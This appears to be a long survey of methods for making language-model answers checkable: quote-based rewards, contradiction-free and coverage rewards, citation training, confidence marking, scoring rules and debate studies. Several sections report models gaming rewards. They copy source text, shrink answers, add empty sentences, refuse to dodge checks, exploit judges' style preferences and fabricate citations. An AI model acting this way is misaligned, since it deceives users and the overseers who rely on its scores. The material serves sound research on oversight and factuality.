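GopherCite also uses the reward model to decline questions, answering "I don't know" if the best candidate scores below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. Reference answers written by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions, but they covered all of them.

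Menick and colleagues warn that a supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Requiring a quote is partly responsible for such errors, because hardly anyone has published a denial that Red Bull makes wings grow, which leaves nothing to quote for the true answer. The reward model also received the quote without the surrounding page, so it couldn't penalize a quote that the next sentence contradicted.

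### Quoting from memory

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, did without both the search engine and the raters. They trained models to repeat passages of Wikipedia that the models had memorized. Their measure, QUIP, takes every run of 25 characters in an answer *x* and computes the share that occur somewhere in Wikipedia:

$$\text{QUIP}(x)=\frac{\text{number of 25-character runs in } x \text{ that occur in Wikipedia}}{\text{number of 25-character runs in } x}.$$

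A 100-character sentence has 76 overlapping runs of 25 characters. If the model copies the sentence but gets one digit of a year wrong in the middle, 25 of the runs no longer match, and the sentence still scores 51/76, or 67%. The score also doesn't depend on which article a run comes from, so words about one person count as a match in a sentence about another.

For each of 20,000 questions, the researchers sampled several answers and looked for two with clearly different overlap but nearly the same length. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Llama 2 7B's overlap rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on similar questions and from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from another source. When the model continued Wikipedia passages, overlap rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. Without the rule on length, the trained model's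 answers were about 10% shorter.

Answers also became somewhat more accurate. The share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, while scores on general tests fell by less than two points. But the output is ordinary prose with no quotation marks or named sources, so a reader can't see which parts are copied, although a program with an index of Wikipedia can find them. Zhang and colleagues also note that many short matches score as well as one long one.

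### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

Later methods check the content of an answer during training. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reward an answer only if retrieved documents contradict nothing in it. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, and it works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers collect real user questions that call for facts. For each one they search Google with a reference answer and store up to ten web pages. They drop questions with fewer than three pages.
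2. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant chunks of the stored pages.
4. A second model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer beside those chunks and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.
5. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

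$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two answers in a group of eight pass, each gets +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and these scores don't change the model. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

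This reward fails open, because it passes claims that the documents don't mention. It also passes "I don't know" as an answer, and a model judge decides the verdict.

Chen and colleagues chose all-or-nothing scoring because a model can raise a graded score without fixing its errors. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one of them false. Graded scoring gives it 90%, and adding ten obviously true claims raises the score to 95%. All-or-nothing scoring gives 0 in both cases. It also requires reading each answer only once, which made training two to four times as fast as it was when every claim was checked separately.

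They compared it with a graded reward based on VeriScore, which, like FActScore, computes the share of supported claims. The results are for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

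The two rewards give similar results on long answers. They differ more on short answers and in chat quality, where the model trained on the graded reward drifted towards vague, high-level statements. The skill tests cover mathematics, coding and following instructions as well as chat. Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%, so this stopping rule also helped preserve skills.

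Most of the gain on short answers came from declining to answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, the model went from about 20 right and 71 wrong answers per hundred questions to 18 right and 27 wrong, and it declined the other 55. Training had not made the model less able to answer, since it got 20.6% right when the prompt required a guess, compared with 20.2% before training.

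Long answers became shorter. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). All-or-nothing scoring favors shorter answers by design. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims has a 21% chance of being error-free, and one with 14 claims has a 49% chance. In one test with too weak a penalty for drifting, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty stopped this.

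### Paying for coverage as well

The binary reward does not reward a model for including more facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, KLCF, that does. KLCF does its retrieval before training. The original model answers each question eight times, and software checks the claims against Wikipedia, much as FActScore does. The supported claims form a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims together are used to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

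During training, an answer earns three scores. If a checklist has ten facts and the answer states six correctly, contradicts two and omits two, its recall is 6/10 and its precision is 6/8. The third score is the small model's average estimate for all claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist. Li and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training reward | Supported claims in biographies (FActScore) | Recall on LongWiki | Answers a judge preferred to the original model's (LongFact) |
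|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 66.1% | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truth estimate, equally weighted | 61.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Truth estimate only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

The model in the last row has the highest accuracy but would be the worst choice for most users, because it left out nearly half of what it used to cover. The mixture is somewhat less accurate but keeps the content. After 20 hours of preparation, computing these scores took about a fifth as long as running FActScore with its searches. But the checklist contains only facts the original model could already state, so training can't reward new knowledge. The small model may also repeat the original's mistakes, though its Wikipedia labels should correct some of them.

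Nobody has compared KLCF with the binary reward on the same model and tests. The binary reward seems better when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, and KLCF seems better when the reader wants a full account. Neither makes the output easier to check, because the answers contain no quotes or identifiers.

### Rewarding the citations themselves

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports in which each citation points to a short passage. The model first learned to imitate about 16,000 research sessions by GPT-5. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a model judge scored each report against criteria for that question, and separate rewards covered format, searching and citations. Another model wrote the first criteria from search results, then kept adding new ones after comparing the latest reports from the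 model in training. New criteria can penalize faults that appear during training, such as copying retrieved text to make citations look precise.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. On the benchmark of scientific questions, which also scores citations, its score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. The other open research models produce no citations and get zero for that part, which inflates DR Tulu's lead over them.

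Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward search agents for documenting each step towards an answer. In an invented example, the question is about a film whose director studied in Prague and whose composer won an Oscar. A model splits the question into four statements: who directed the film, where that person studied, who composed the music, and that the composer won an Oscar. A statement counts if the agent names the people involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements links it to the film. If the agent names an Oscar winner who had nothing to do with the film, it gets no reward for the statement about the Oscar, even though that statement is true and has a source.

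An agent that gets the final answer wrong receives no reward. A correct answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for the share of statements that count, measured against the best attempt in the group. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 24.8% accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, compared with 18.9% when training rewarded only the final answer. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so attaching a citation to the wrong sentence doesn't lower the reward. An agent could also cite every page it found, so the researchers count at most the first 20 addresses.

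Some rewards need no judge because the right source is known in advance. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model on 350 passages from papers, each with its citation removed. The model searches and must pick one of the papers it has retrieved, so it can't invent one. Its reward depends only on that final choice. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a model to mark the part of a page image that contains the evidence. While the model is still narrowing its search, the score is the share of the true region that its selection covers. A model could get full marks on that score by selecting the whole page, so the score for the final citation divides the overlap by the total area that the two regions cover together. A selection that contains the true region but is four times as large gets 100% on the first score and 25% on the second.

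A reward also has to cover the claims that most need a source. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) reports that models chose sentences with numbers for citation up to 22.6% less often than people did, and sentences with personal names up to 20.1% less often. Claims with numbers or names are among the easiest to check against a record. Training with DPO on human choices brought the models' choices closer to people's.

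### Copied, empty and missing sentences

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough measurements of how models game such rewards. It starts from a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a model judge finds supported by the retrieved passages. Sentences copied from the passages nearly always pass. On one dataset, ASQA, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

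The researchers trained the model on this reward with no penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of text that was copied rose from 39% to 73%, and the share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

They then tried the usual remedies. The table gives averages for the same model over five datasets. An empty sentence is one that the judge accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

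| Training | Unsupported share of the model's own sentences | Supported own sentences per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28% | 5% |
| Support reward, with a penalty for drifting | 3.9% | 2.03 | 32% | 23% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 0.9% | 1.22 | 82% | 80% |
| Support reward for each sentence | 3.1% | 2.16 | 26% | 12% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 13% | 0.2% |

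The model had the lowest error rate under the penalty for copying because it declined to answer four out of five questions. Since any inoffensive sentence could earn the reward, the model predictably found a new shortcut each time a remedy blocked one.

Authored-sentence credit is the fix that Pham and colleagues propose. A sentence earns credit only if the model copied less than half of it, the question alone doesn't support it, and the passages do. The credit then depends on the judge's confidence *p*:

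$$\phi(p)=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right).$$

A sentence scores 0 if *p* is 50% or below, 0.58 if it is 75%, and 1 if it is 100%. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the score of its whole answer, so a copied sentence benefits from being in a good answer. Here, training removes that benefit by comparing each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers.

Across four models and five datasets, the method cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported sentences by 46%. A judge model from a different family, not used in training, measured the errors. Human annotators confirmed the direction of the change on one model, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. However, the trained models decline to answer less often when the passages don't contain an answer, and in those cases the judge preferred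 the original model's refusal.

Copying source text counts as cheating in some products but not in others. A clinical tool that displays guideline text, for example, should copy it exactly. GopherCite's format avoids the conflict by keeping the answer and the quote in separate fields, so a system can require the quote to be copied exactly and judge whether it supports the answer.

### Pleasing the judge

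A model can also learn to satisfy the judge's preferences without becoming more accurate. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with a reward for general answer quality, scored from 0 to 10 by a model judge, the share of wrong claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Correcting a factual error in one sample answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1. When the verifier from their own method rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the trained model exploited the verifier's preference for certain writing styles. A yes-or-no verdict on contradictions was harder to exploit in this way.

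The judge's instructions can encourage a model to game the reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, the judge rates a sentence "fully supported" if most of its information comes from the cited snippet and the two are "almost identical". That wording favours copying, and a sentence with a false detail can pass if the rest matches the snippet. Format also makes up 40% of the citation reward, so a well-formatted citation can receive some reward even when it doesn't support the claim. A mechanical check could make proper format and an existing source conditions for any reward, so that the score would depend only on support.

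### Trained to cite, with nothing to cite

Adding more citations is the simplest way to look well sourced. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested twelve open models, without search access, on 900 questions about law, medicine and science. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and the others had been trained further to follow instructions and please users. When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models and fell from 9% to under 1% in the base models. Asking only for a longer answer raised the further-trained models' share to 45%, so length explains only part of the rise.

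In the same study, a simple preference model was trained on surface features of citations, without labels showing which ones were real. It preferred the output of further-trained models 86% of the time, because that output contained more citations. A reward based on such preferences would encourage fabrication, but the study doesn't show that the fabrication arose this way. Most of the increase was already present after imitation training, before any reward for preferred answers, and the models may have been doing what the prompt asked. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes only the reward.

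*GRACE* (2026) found a similar problem in a small model fine-tuned on Canadian law. When given the statute, the model quoted 1.8 passages per answer, up from 0.3 before fine-tuning, and about the same share of its quotes were verbatim. Without the statute, it still cited freely, but only 44.6% of the sections it cited were relevant, compared with 74.3% for the original model. Both models also produced many more quotes that matched nothing in the law when they didn't have the statute. The fine-tuning had taught the model to cite but not what the law says, so a system built on it should block citations when the search returns nothing.

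## Marking the claims that cannot be checked

If the search finds nothing and the citation is blocked, the sentence still has no source, and the reader needs to be able to see that. The model can label its own claims as sourced, inferred or uncertain, or a checker can mark each claim that passes and leave the rest unmarked, as in the fail-closed display of Proof-Carrying Numbers.

A model can label any sentence, including an opinion or a guess about causes, but the label is only as reliable as the model. A mark from a checking program is more reliable for what the program tests, but a claim it leaves unmarked could be false, true but unsourced, or impossible for any program to test.

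### Self-labelled chart descriptions

A University of Utah study, *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026), tried self-labelling on chart descriptions for blind and low-vision readers, who may have no way to compare a description with the image. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each described 102 charts under four conditions. They received the image with its accompanying material (such as a data table or caption), the material alone, the image alone, or the image with a notice that the researchers were withholding the material. The prompt asked for one label per claim:

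- **Direct:** the supplied material states the claim or yields it by direct calculation.
- **Derived:** the model worked the claim out, for example by comparing rows or reading a trend off the image. It had to add what it did.
- **Speculative:** the claim comes from general knowledge. The model had to name the field or source.

The labels partly reflected the content. The models labelled 73.9% of claims as speculative in the section of each description on real-world significance, compared with 13.8% in the section on what the chart was about. When the models also received the material accompanying the image, the share of direct claims rose by 10.4 percentage points for Gemini and 6.9 for GPT, but did not clearly change for Llama.

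But the labels also changed with the wording of the prompt. With the notice about withheld material, Gemini and GPT labelled more claims as direct than with the image alone, by 5.5 and 3.5 points, although they had no more evidence. All three models rated their evidence as more complete, with GPT's average rising from 1.83 to 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 5. The two prompts differed in other ways too, so the notice may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the labels changed although the evidence had not, which makes them a poor record of where a claim came from.

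### Why only 77.5% of the "direct" numbers matched

For 76 of the charts, the researchers had machine-readable data to compare with the descriptions. A program extracted 4,210 numbers from claims labelled direct. It counted a number *y* as a match for a value *x* in the data if

$$|y-x|\le\max(0.5,\;0.02\,|x|).$$

Only 3,264 of the numbers matched, or 77.5%. The rate was 79.7% for Gemini, 79.0% for GPT and 71.3% for Llama.

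Part of the shortfall probably comes from reading values off the image, since two of the four conditions supplied nothing else. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the data and other material raised agreement by only 4.5 points for GPT and 6.6 for Llama, with no clear gain for Gemini. The instructions may also have contributed by allowing the direct label for anything directly calculable, so a correct total could have the label without appearing in the table.

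A chart can also differ from the data behind it. One table of penguin measurements has 344 rows, but two lack the values needed to plot them, so the scatterplot has 342 points. GPT and Gemini each reported 342 penguins in one of the conditions, which matches the chart but not the table. That difference is within the study's 2% margin, but an exact comparison with the table would wrongly flag the count as an error.

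The researchers didn't sort the 946 mismatches into errors and false flags, so the true error rate is unknown. The match rate may be too high, because a number only had to be close to some value in the data, even one for another country or year. A margin of 0.5 is also very wide for small values, so a description that gives 0.6 passes if the table contains 0.2.

The two designs would work better together. The model could name the table cell or formula behind each direct claim, and software could remove the "direct" label if the claim doesn't match it. The speculative label needs no such test, because wrongly calling a sourced claim speculative only wastes some of the reader's time. It is therefore sensible to let the model lower a claim's status without a check, but require a check to raise it.

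### Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

This rule depends on the model admitting when it is unsure, and most tests reward the opposite. Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

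If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. With a 10% chance, it averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may grade "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

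Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how much the scoring matters. The last two columns below give the same results rescored with a penalty, in points per hundred questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
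| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, despite making nearly four times as many errors.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering has a better expected score than "I don't know" exactly when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) The question should state the threshold because the right level of caution depends on the use, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given.

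To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models from 2025 write two answers and decline if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this safeguard lowered every model's score (GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who cared about leaderboards would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30.

Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious, though. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

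### A scoring rule for marks

Those tests grade one answer to one question. The same arithmetic can be extended to a long answer in which the model marks some claims as unverified and a checker tests the rest. As an illustration, let an unmarked claim earn 1 if it passes the check and lose *c* if it fails, and let a marked claim earn *m* in either case. If *p* is the chance of passing, leaving the claim unmarked pays when

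$$p-c(1-p)>m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{m+c}{1+c}.$$

With *c* = 3 and *m* = 0, the threshold is 0.75, the same as for declining to answer.

The choice of *m* has a large effect. The table shows the model's best strategy for an answer with ten claims when the penalty for a failure is 3. Six of the claims have a 95% chance of passing, two have an 80% chance and two have a 40% chance.

| Points for a marked claim | Chance of passing needed to leave a claim unmarked | Claims left unmarked | Expected score |
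|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 6 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 97.5% | 0 | 9.0 |

In the last row, the model scores highest by marking every claim, including those that would almost certainly pass, so the marks become useless. The model also has no incentive to search for evidence. If a search would raise a claim's chance of passing from 40% to 95%, the model gains 0.8 points from searching when *m* is 0, but nothing when *m* is 0.9, because marking the claim still scores higher than leaving it unmarked.

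Any positive *m* also rewards padding, since each extra marked guess earns points. If *m* is negative, deleting a claim always scores better than marking it, because deletion earns 0. If *m* is zero, marking and deleting score the same, so the designer needs a separate measure of coverage to keep useful claims in the answer.

The rule also depends on the chance of passing the check, which can be very different from the chance of being true. Let *q* be the chance that a claim is true, *s* the share of true claims that the checker passes, and *f* the share of false ones that it passes. Then

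$$p=q\,s+(1-q)\,f.$$

The label-matching checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built for research papers certified 49% of properly sourced numbers. If a correct number has that chance of passing, the model should mark even a number it rates as 100% likely to be right, because 49% is below the 75% threshold. Their simple search for digits, by contrast, accepted at least 87% of unsupported numbers. If it also accepts every correct number, a number the model rates as 20% likely to be right has a 90% chance of passing, so the model should leave it unmarked.

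A developer therefore needs to measure the checker's mistakes before using its results as a reward. The display should also mark claims for which no evidence passed the check differently from claims in which the model has low confidence, because a single mark would confuse the two.

### Training models to rate each claim

Asking a model to express doubt works badly. *UNCLE* (2025) told models writing long answers to say when they were unsure. Four commercial models did so for between 0.8% and 6% of the facts they didn't know. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions gave high confidence scores on scientific questions whether or not they were right, with no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy.

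Training helps considerably. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, taught Llama 3 8B to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. In one version, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on

$$f\ln k+(1-f)\ln(1-k),$$

where *f* is the sentence's factual accuracy as judged by a model and *k* is the stated confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A false sentence costs 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.9, so confident errors are the most expensive.

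On biographies, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.01 with prompting alone to 0.69 after this training, and the mean squared gap between the two fell by half. The answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before, so the method kept its coverage and gave errors lower scores, but didn't remove them. Each score covers a whole sentence, so it doesn't single out a wrong date in a sentence that is otherwise right.

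Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, rate single claims and delete the doubtful ones. Their method, CURE, trains a model in stages:

1. The model learns to break its answer into separate claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Further training rewards claims that are relevant and possible to verify.
2. It learns from pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence scores. In the preferred answer, another model has corrected the scores to fit the results of a fact check.
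3. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct claims. The reward affects only the words of the claims and leaves the confidence scores alone.

After training, software drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8, and the model writes an answer from the rest with their confidence scores beside them. In stage 3, a correct claim adds 0.4 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. This is the marking rule with *m* = 0 and *c* = 1.5, except that the model omits a claim instead of marking it.

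With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of open-ended factual questions. Liu and Wang report coverage only in a plot, where it stays competitive with the original model's. Raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy but omits more of the expected facts.

The confidence scores are still weak. On the benchmark FactBench, a randomly chosen correct claim had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67% of the time (chance would give 50%). On biographies the figure was 68%, below the original model's 69%. When Liu and Wang applied the method to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, only 24.6% of the claims in its biographies were correct.

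The separate stages matter because rewarding correct claims and well-matched confidence together fails. When Liu and Wang tried it, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Most claims became correct as training went on, so high confidence was usually rewarded, and the model learned to use it everywhere. Too large a reward for marking would instead teach the model to mark every claim as doubtful.

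A model can also signal uncertainty while it is still reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares a special marker written at this stage with a final confidence score. Software could use such a marker to start a search before the doubtful claim reaches the answer.

### Mark it, delete it or say less

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated confidence scores and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is perfectly calibrated because it is wrong every time and attaches 0% confidence to every answer. They suggest that withholding such answers may be better than showing them, particularly to people who ignore warnings.

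Low confidence can look even stranger when expressed in words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to attach phrases that match their confidence, and the phrase for a confidence between 10% and 20% is "It is almost impossible." It would be better for a biography to omit a birthplace than to state it and then call it almost impossible.

But deletion also removes true claims, and it removes many when the scores are weak. Suppose an answer has 80 correct claims and 20 wrong ones, and a threshold keeps 80% of the correct claims and half of the wrong ones, which is roughly how well CURE's scores separate the two. The reader gets 64 correct claims and 10 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. Of the 26 deleted claims, 16 were correct. Marking those 26 instead would keep the 16 correct claims but also leave the 10 wrong ones on the page.

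Whether to omit or mark a doubtful claim depends on what the reader would do with it. A doubtful birth date in a biography is easy to leave out. A possible drug interaction is worth marking even at low confidence, because a pharmacist can look it up, and a reader might take its absence to mean that no interaction exists. If software does delete claims, it should at least report how many, because readers can't tell that a sentence is missing from a long report. GopherCite's "I don't know" avoids this problem because it replaces the whole answer.

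Sometimes the model can make a doubtful claim less specific instead of marking it. One of Liu and Wang's training prompts is about a clash between police and strikers in Chicago in 1886. It assigns a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several, and the sample answer uses the vaguer wording. This avoids a probable error but makes the claim harder to check, since code can compare "two" with a record more easily than "several". A model with access to sources should look for the number first.

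### Predictions, causes, summaries and opinions

Some claims need a mark however confident the model is, because no available check fully covers them. A prediction, for example, cannbe checked against a record until its date arrives, but the model can make it testable by stating a quantity, a deadline and the source that will settle it. "Sulphur dioxide emissions will keep falling" lacks all three. If the prediction is someone else's, a program can already check that they made it, but the display should make clear that only the attribution was verified.

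Causal claims often combine a checkable fact with an uncheckable explanation. The Utah study gives the example of a chart in which stock prices drop sharply in 2008. The drop is in the data, but linking it to the financial crisis requires outside knowledge. If both are in one sentence, readers may think a mark on the number also applies to the cause. The model should write them as separate claims and either cite a source for the second or label it as its own interpretation. A source makes it possible to check who proposed the explanation, though the explanation may still be wrong.

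Summaries are hard to check because the error may be in what they leave out. If the model supports "Most trials found a benefit" with a list of the trials and their results, code can check the count, but not whether the list omits unfavourable trials. Marks on individual claims don't help, since a missing trial has no sentence to mark. A note on the whole summary, with the search terms and the rule for including trials, helps the reader start looking for missing ones.

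An opinion should be labeled "opinion" rather than "uncertain", because "uncertain" suggests that more evidence would settle the matter. The label shouldn't exempt facts in the same sentence from checking. If a model writes that a city's 12% fare rise was unfair, a program can still check the 12% figure.

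## What checkable outputs do for readers and judges

Quotes, links and marks are worth adding only if they help the people and models that rely on an answer. They could make checking faster or verdicts more accurate, but they could also raise trust without doing either, which is harmful when the answer is wrong. Most studies measure only one or two of these effects.

### Two models argue about a hidden story

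The largest gains in accuracy come from debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read.

1. Each question had two possible answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. The researchers assigned each answer to a copy of GPT-4 Turbo that had the full story.
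2. In each of three rounds, both copies wrote an argument of up to 150 words. The system generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive.
3. Whenever a debater quoted the story, software searched for the exact words and marked the quote as verified or unverified. The instructions told the judge to trust only verified quotes.
4. The judge read the transcript and chose an answer.

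For comparison, the researchers tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant had the same quote tool, but its assigned answer was wrong half the time.

| What the judge had | Language model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and both answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap.

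It is unclear how much of this gain came from the quote check. In a separate test with language model judges, Khan and colleagues removed the quotes and left only the arguments. Accuracy fell because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they kept only the quotes, accuracy rose well above that of the normal debate. Quotes therefore help, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because removing the quotes also removed their marks. To isolate it, researchers would need to show judges the same quotes with and without marks.

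Language model judges sometimes accepted quotes marked as unverified, despite their instructions. A system could prevent this by deleting any quote that fails the check. When human judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes, and checking quotes can't supply better ones.

### Debate without a text to quote

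Debate is less reliable when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes experiments in which debate under this condition was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. The paper also points out that hiding a text from the judge leaves the judge's reasoning ability intact. A model far more capable than its judge would have advantages besides having read more, and a quote check would not remove them.

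In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific and technological developments, again with no hidden text. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, their accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

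Among the language model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be chance. The human judges' 57.6% is far below the 88% in the story debates, but the topics and the judges' starting beliefs differed too much to attribute the gap to the missing quotes.

Some researchers now also use debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, debaters in one experiment were rewarded for convincing a weaker model that acted as judge. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

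### Faster checking with no gain in accuracy

The clearest evidence on how quickly human readers can check outputs comes from the user study of SymGen, the system that links each number in a text to its field in a table. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check summaries of basketball games against the statistics. Each person checked two summaries with links and two without. Some summaries were correct, and in the others the researchers had replaced one value with another from the table that differed from it by no more than 2.

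With the links, people decided about 20% faster, rated the task 14% easier and felt 5% more confident in their verdicts, but they were no better at finding the errors. The planted errors should have been the kind SymGen helps people catch, because each wrong number linked to the wrong field. The study didn't test whether people catch false phrases in the text between the numbers, which has no links.

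### Citations that few people open

A reader has to open a source to benefit from it. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people use Google and one of three AI search tools (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). All of them had a PhD or were working on one, and many of the questions were about their own fields. They hovered over about 12 sources per question and opened about 4 with Google, but hovered over only about 2 and opened about 1 with the AI tools.

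The comparison exaggerates the difference in checking, because Google users have to open pages to get an answer and the AI tools cited only three sources on average. A comparison within the AI tools is more informative. Participants opened an average of 0.48 sources when a question leaned towards their own opinion and 1.72 when it leaned the other way, so they checked less when they were more likely to accept a wrong answer. One participant admitted to noticing only that a source exists and said, "I don't verify it."

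Readers' impressions of an answer are a poor guide to whether its sources support it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), people rated answers from four early AI search tools. The answers that seemed most helpful often had more unsupported statements or inaccurate citations. Tools that copied closely from web pages cited them more accurately, but readers found their answers less useful. These tools have changed a great deal since then.

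### Sources, trust and physicians' decisions

The randomized study *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. Thirty urologists assessed the answers to ten cancer cases.

| Rating | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
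| Sources properly attributed | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

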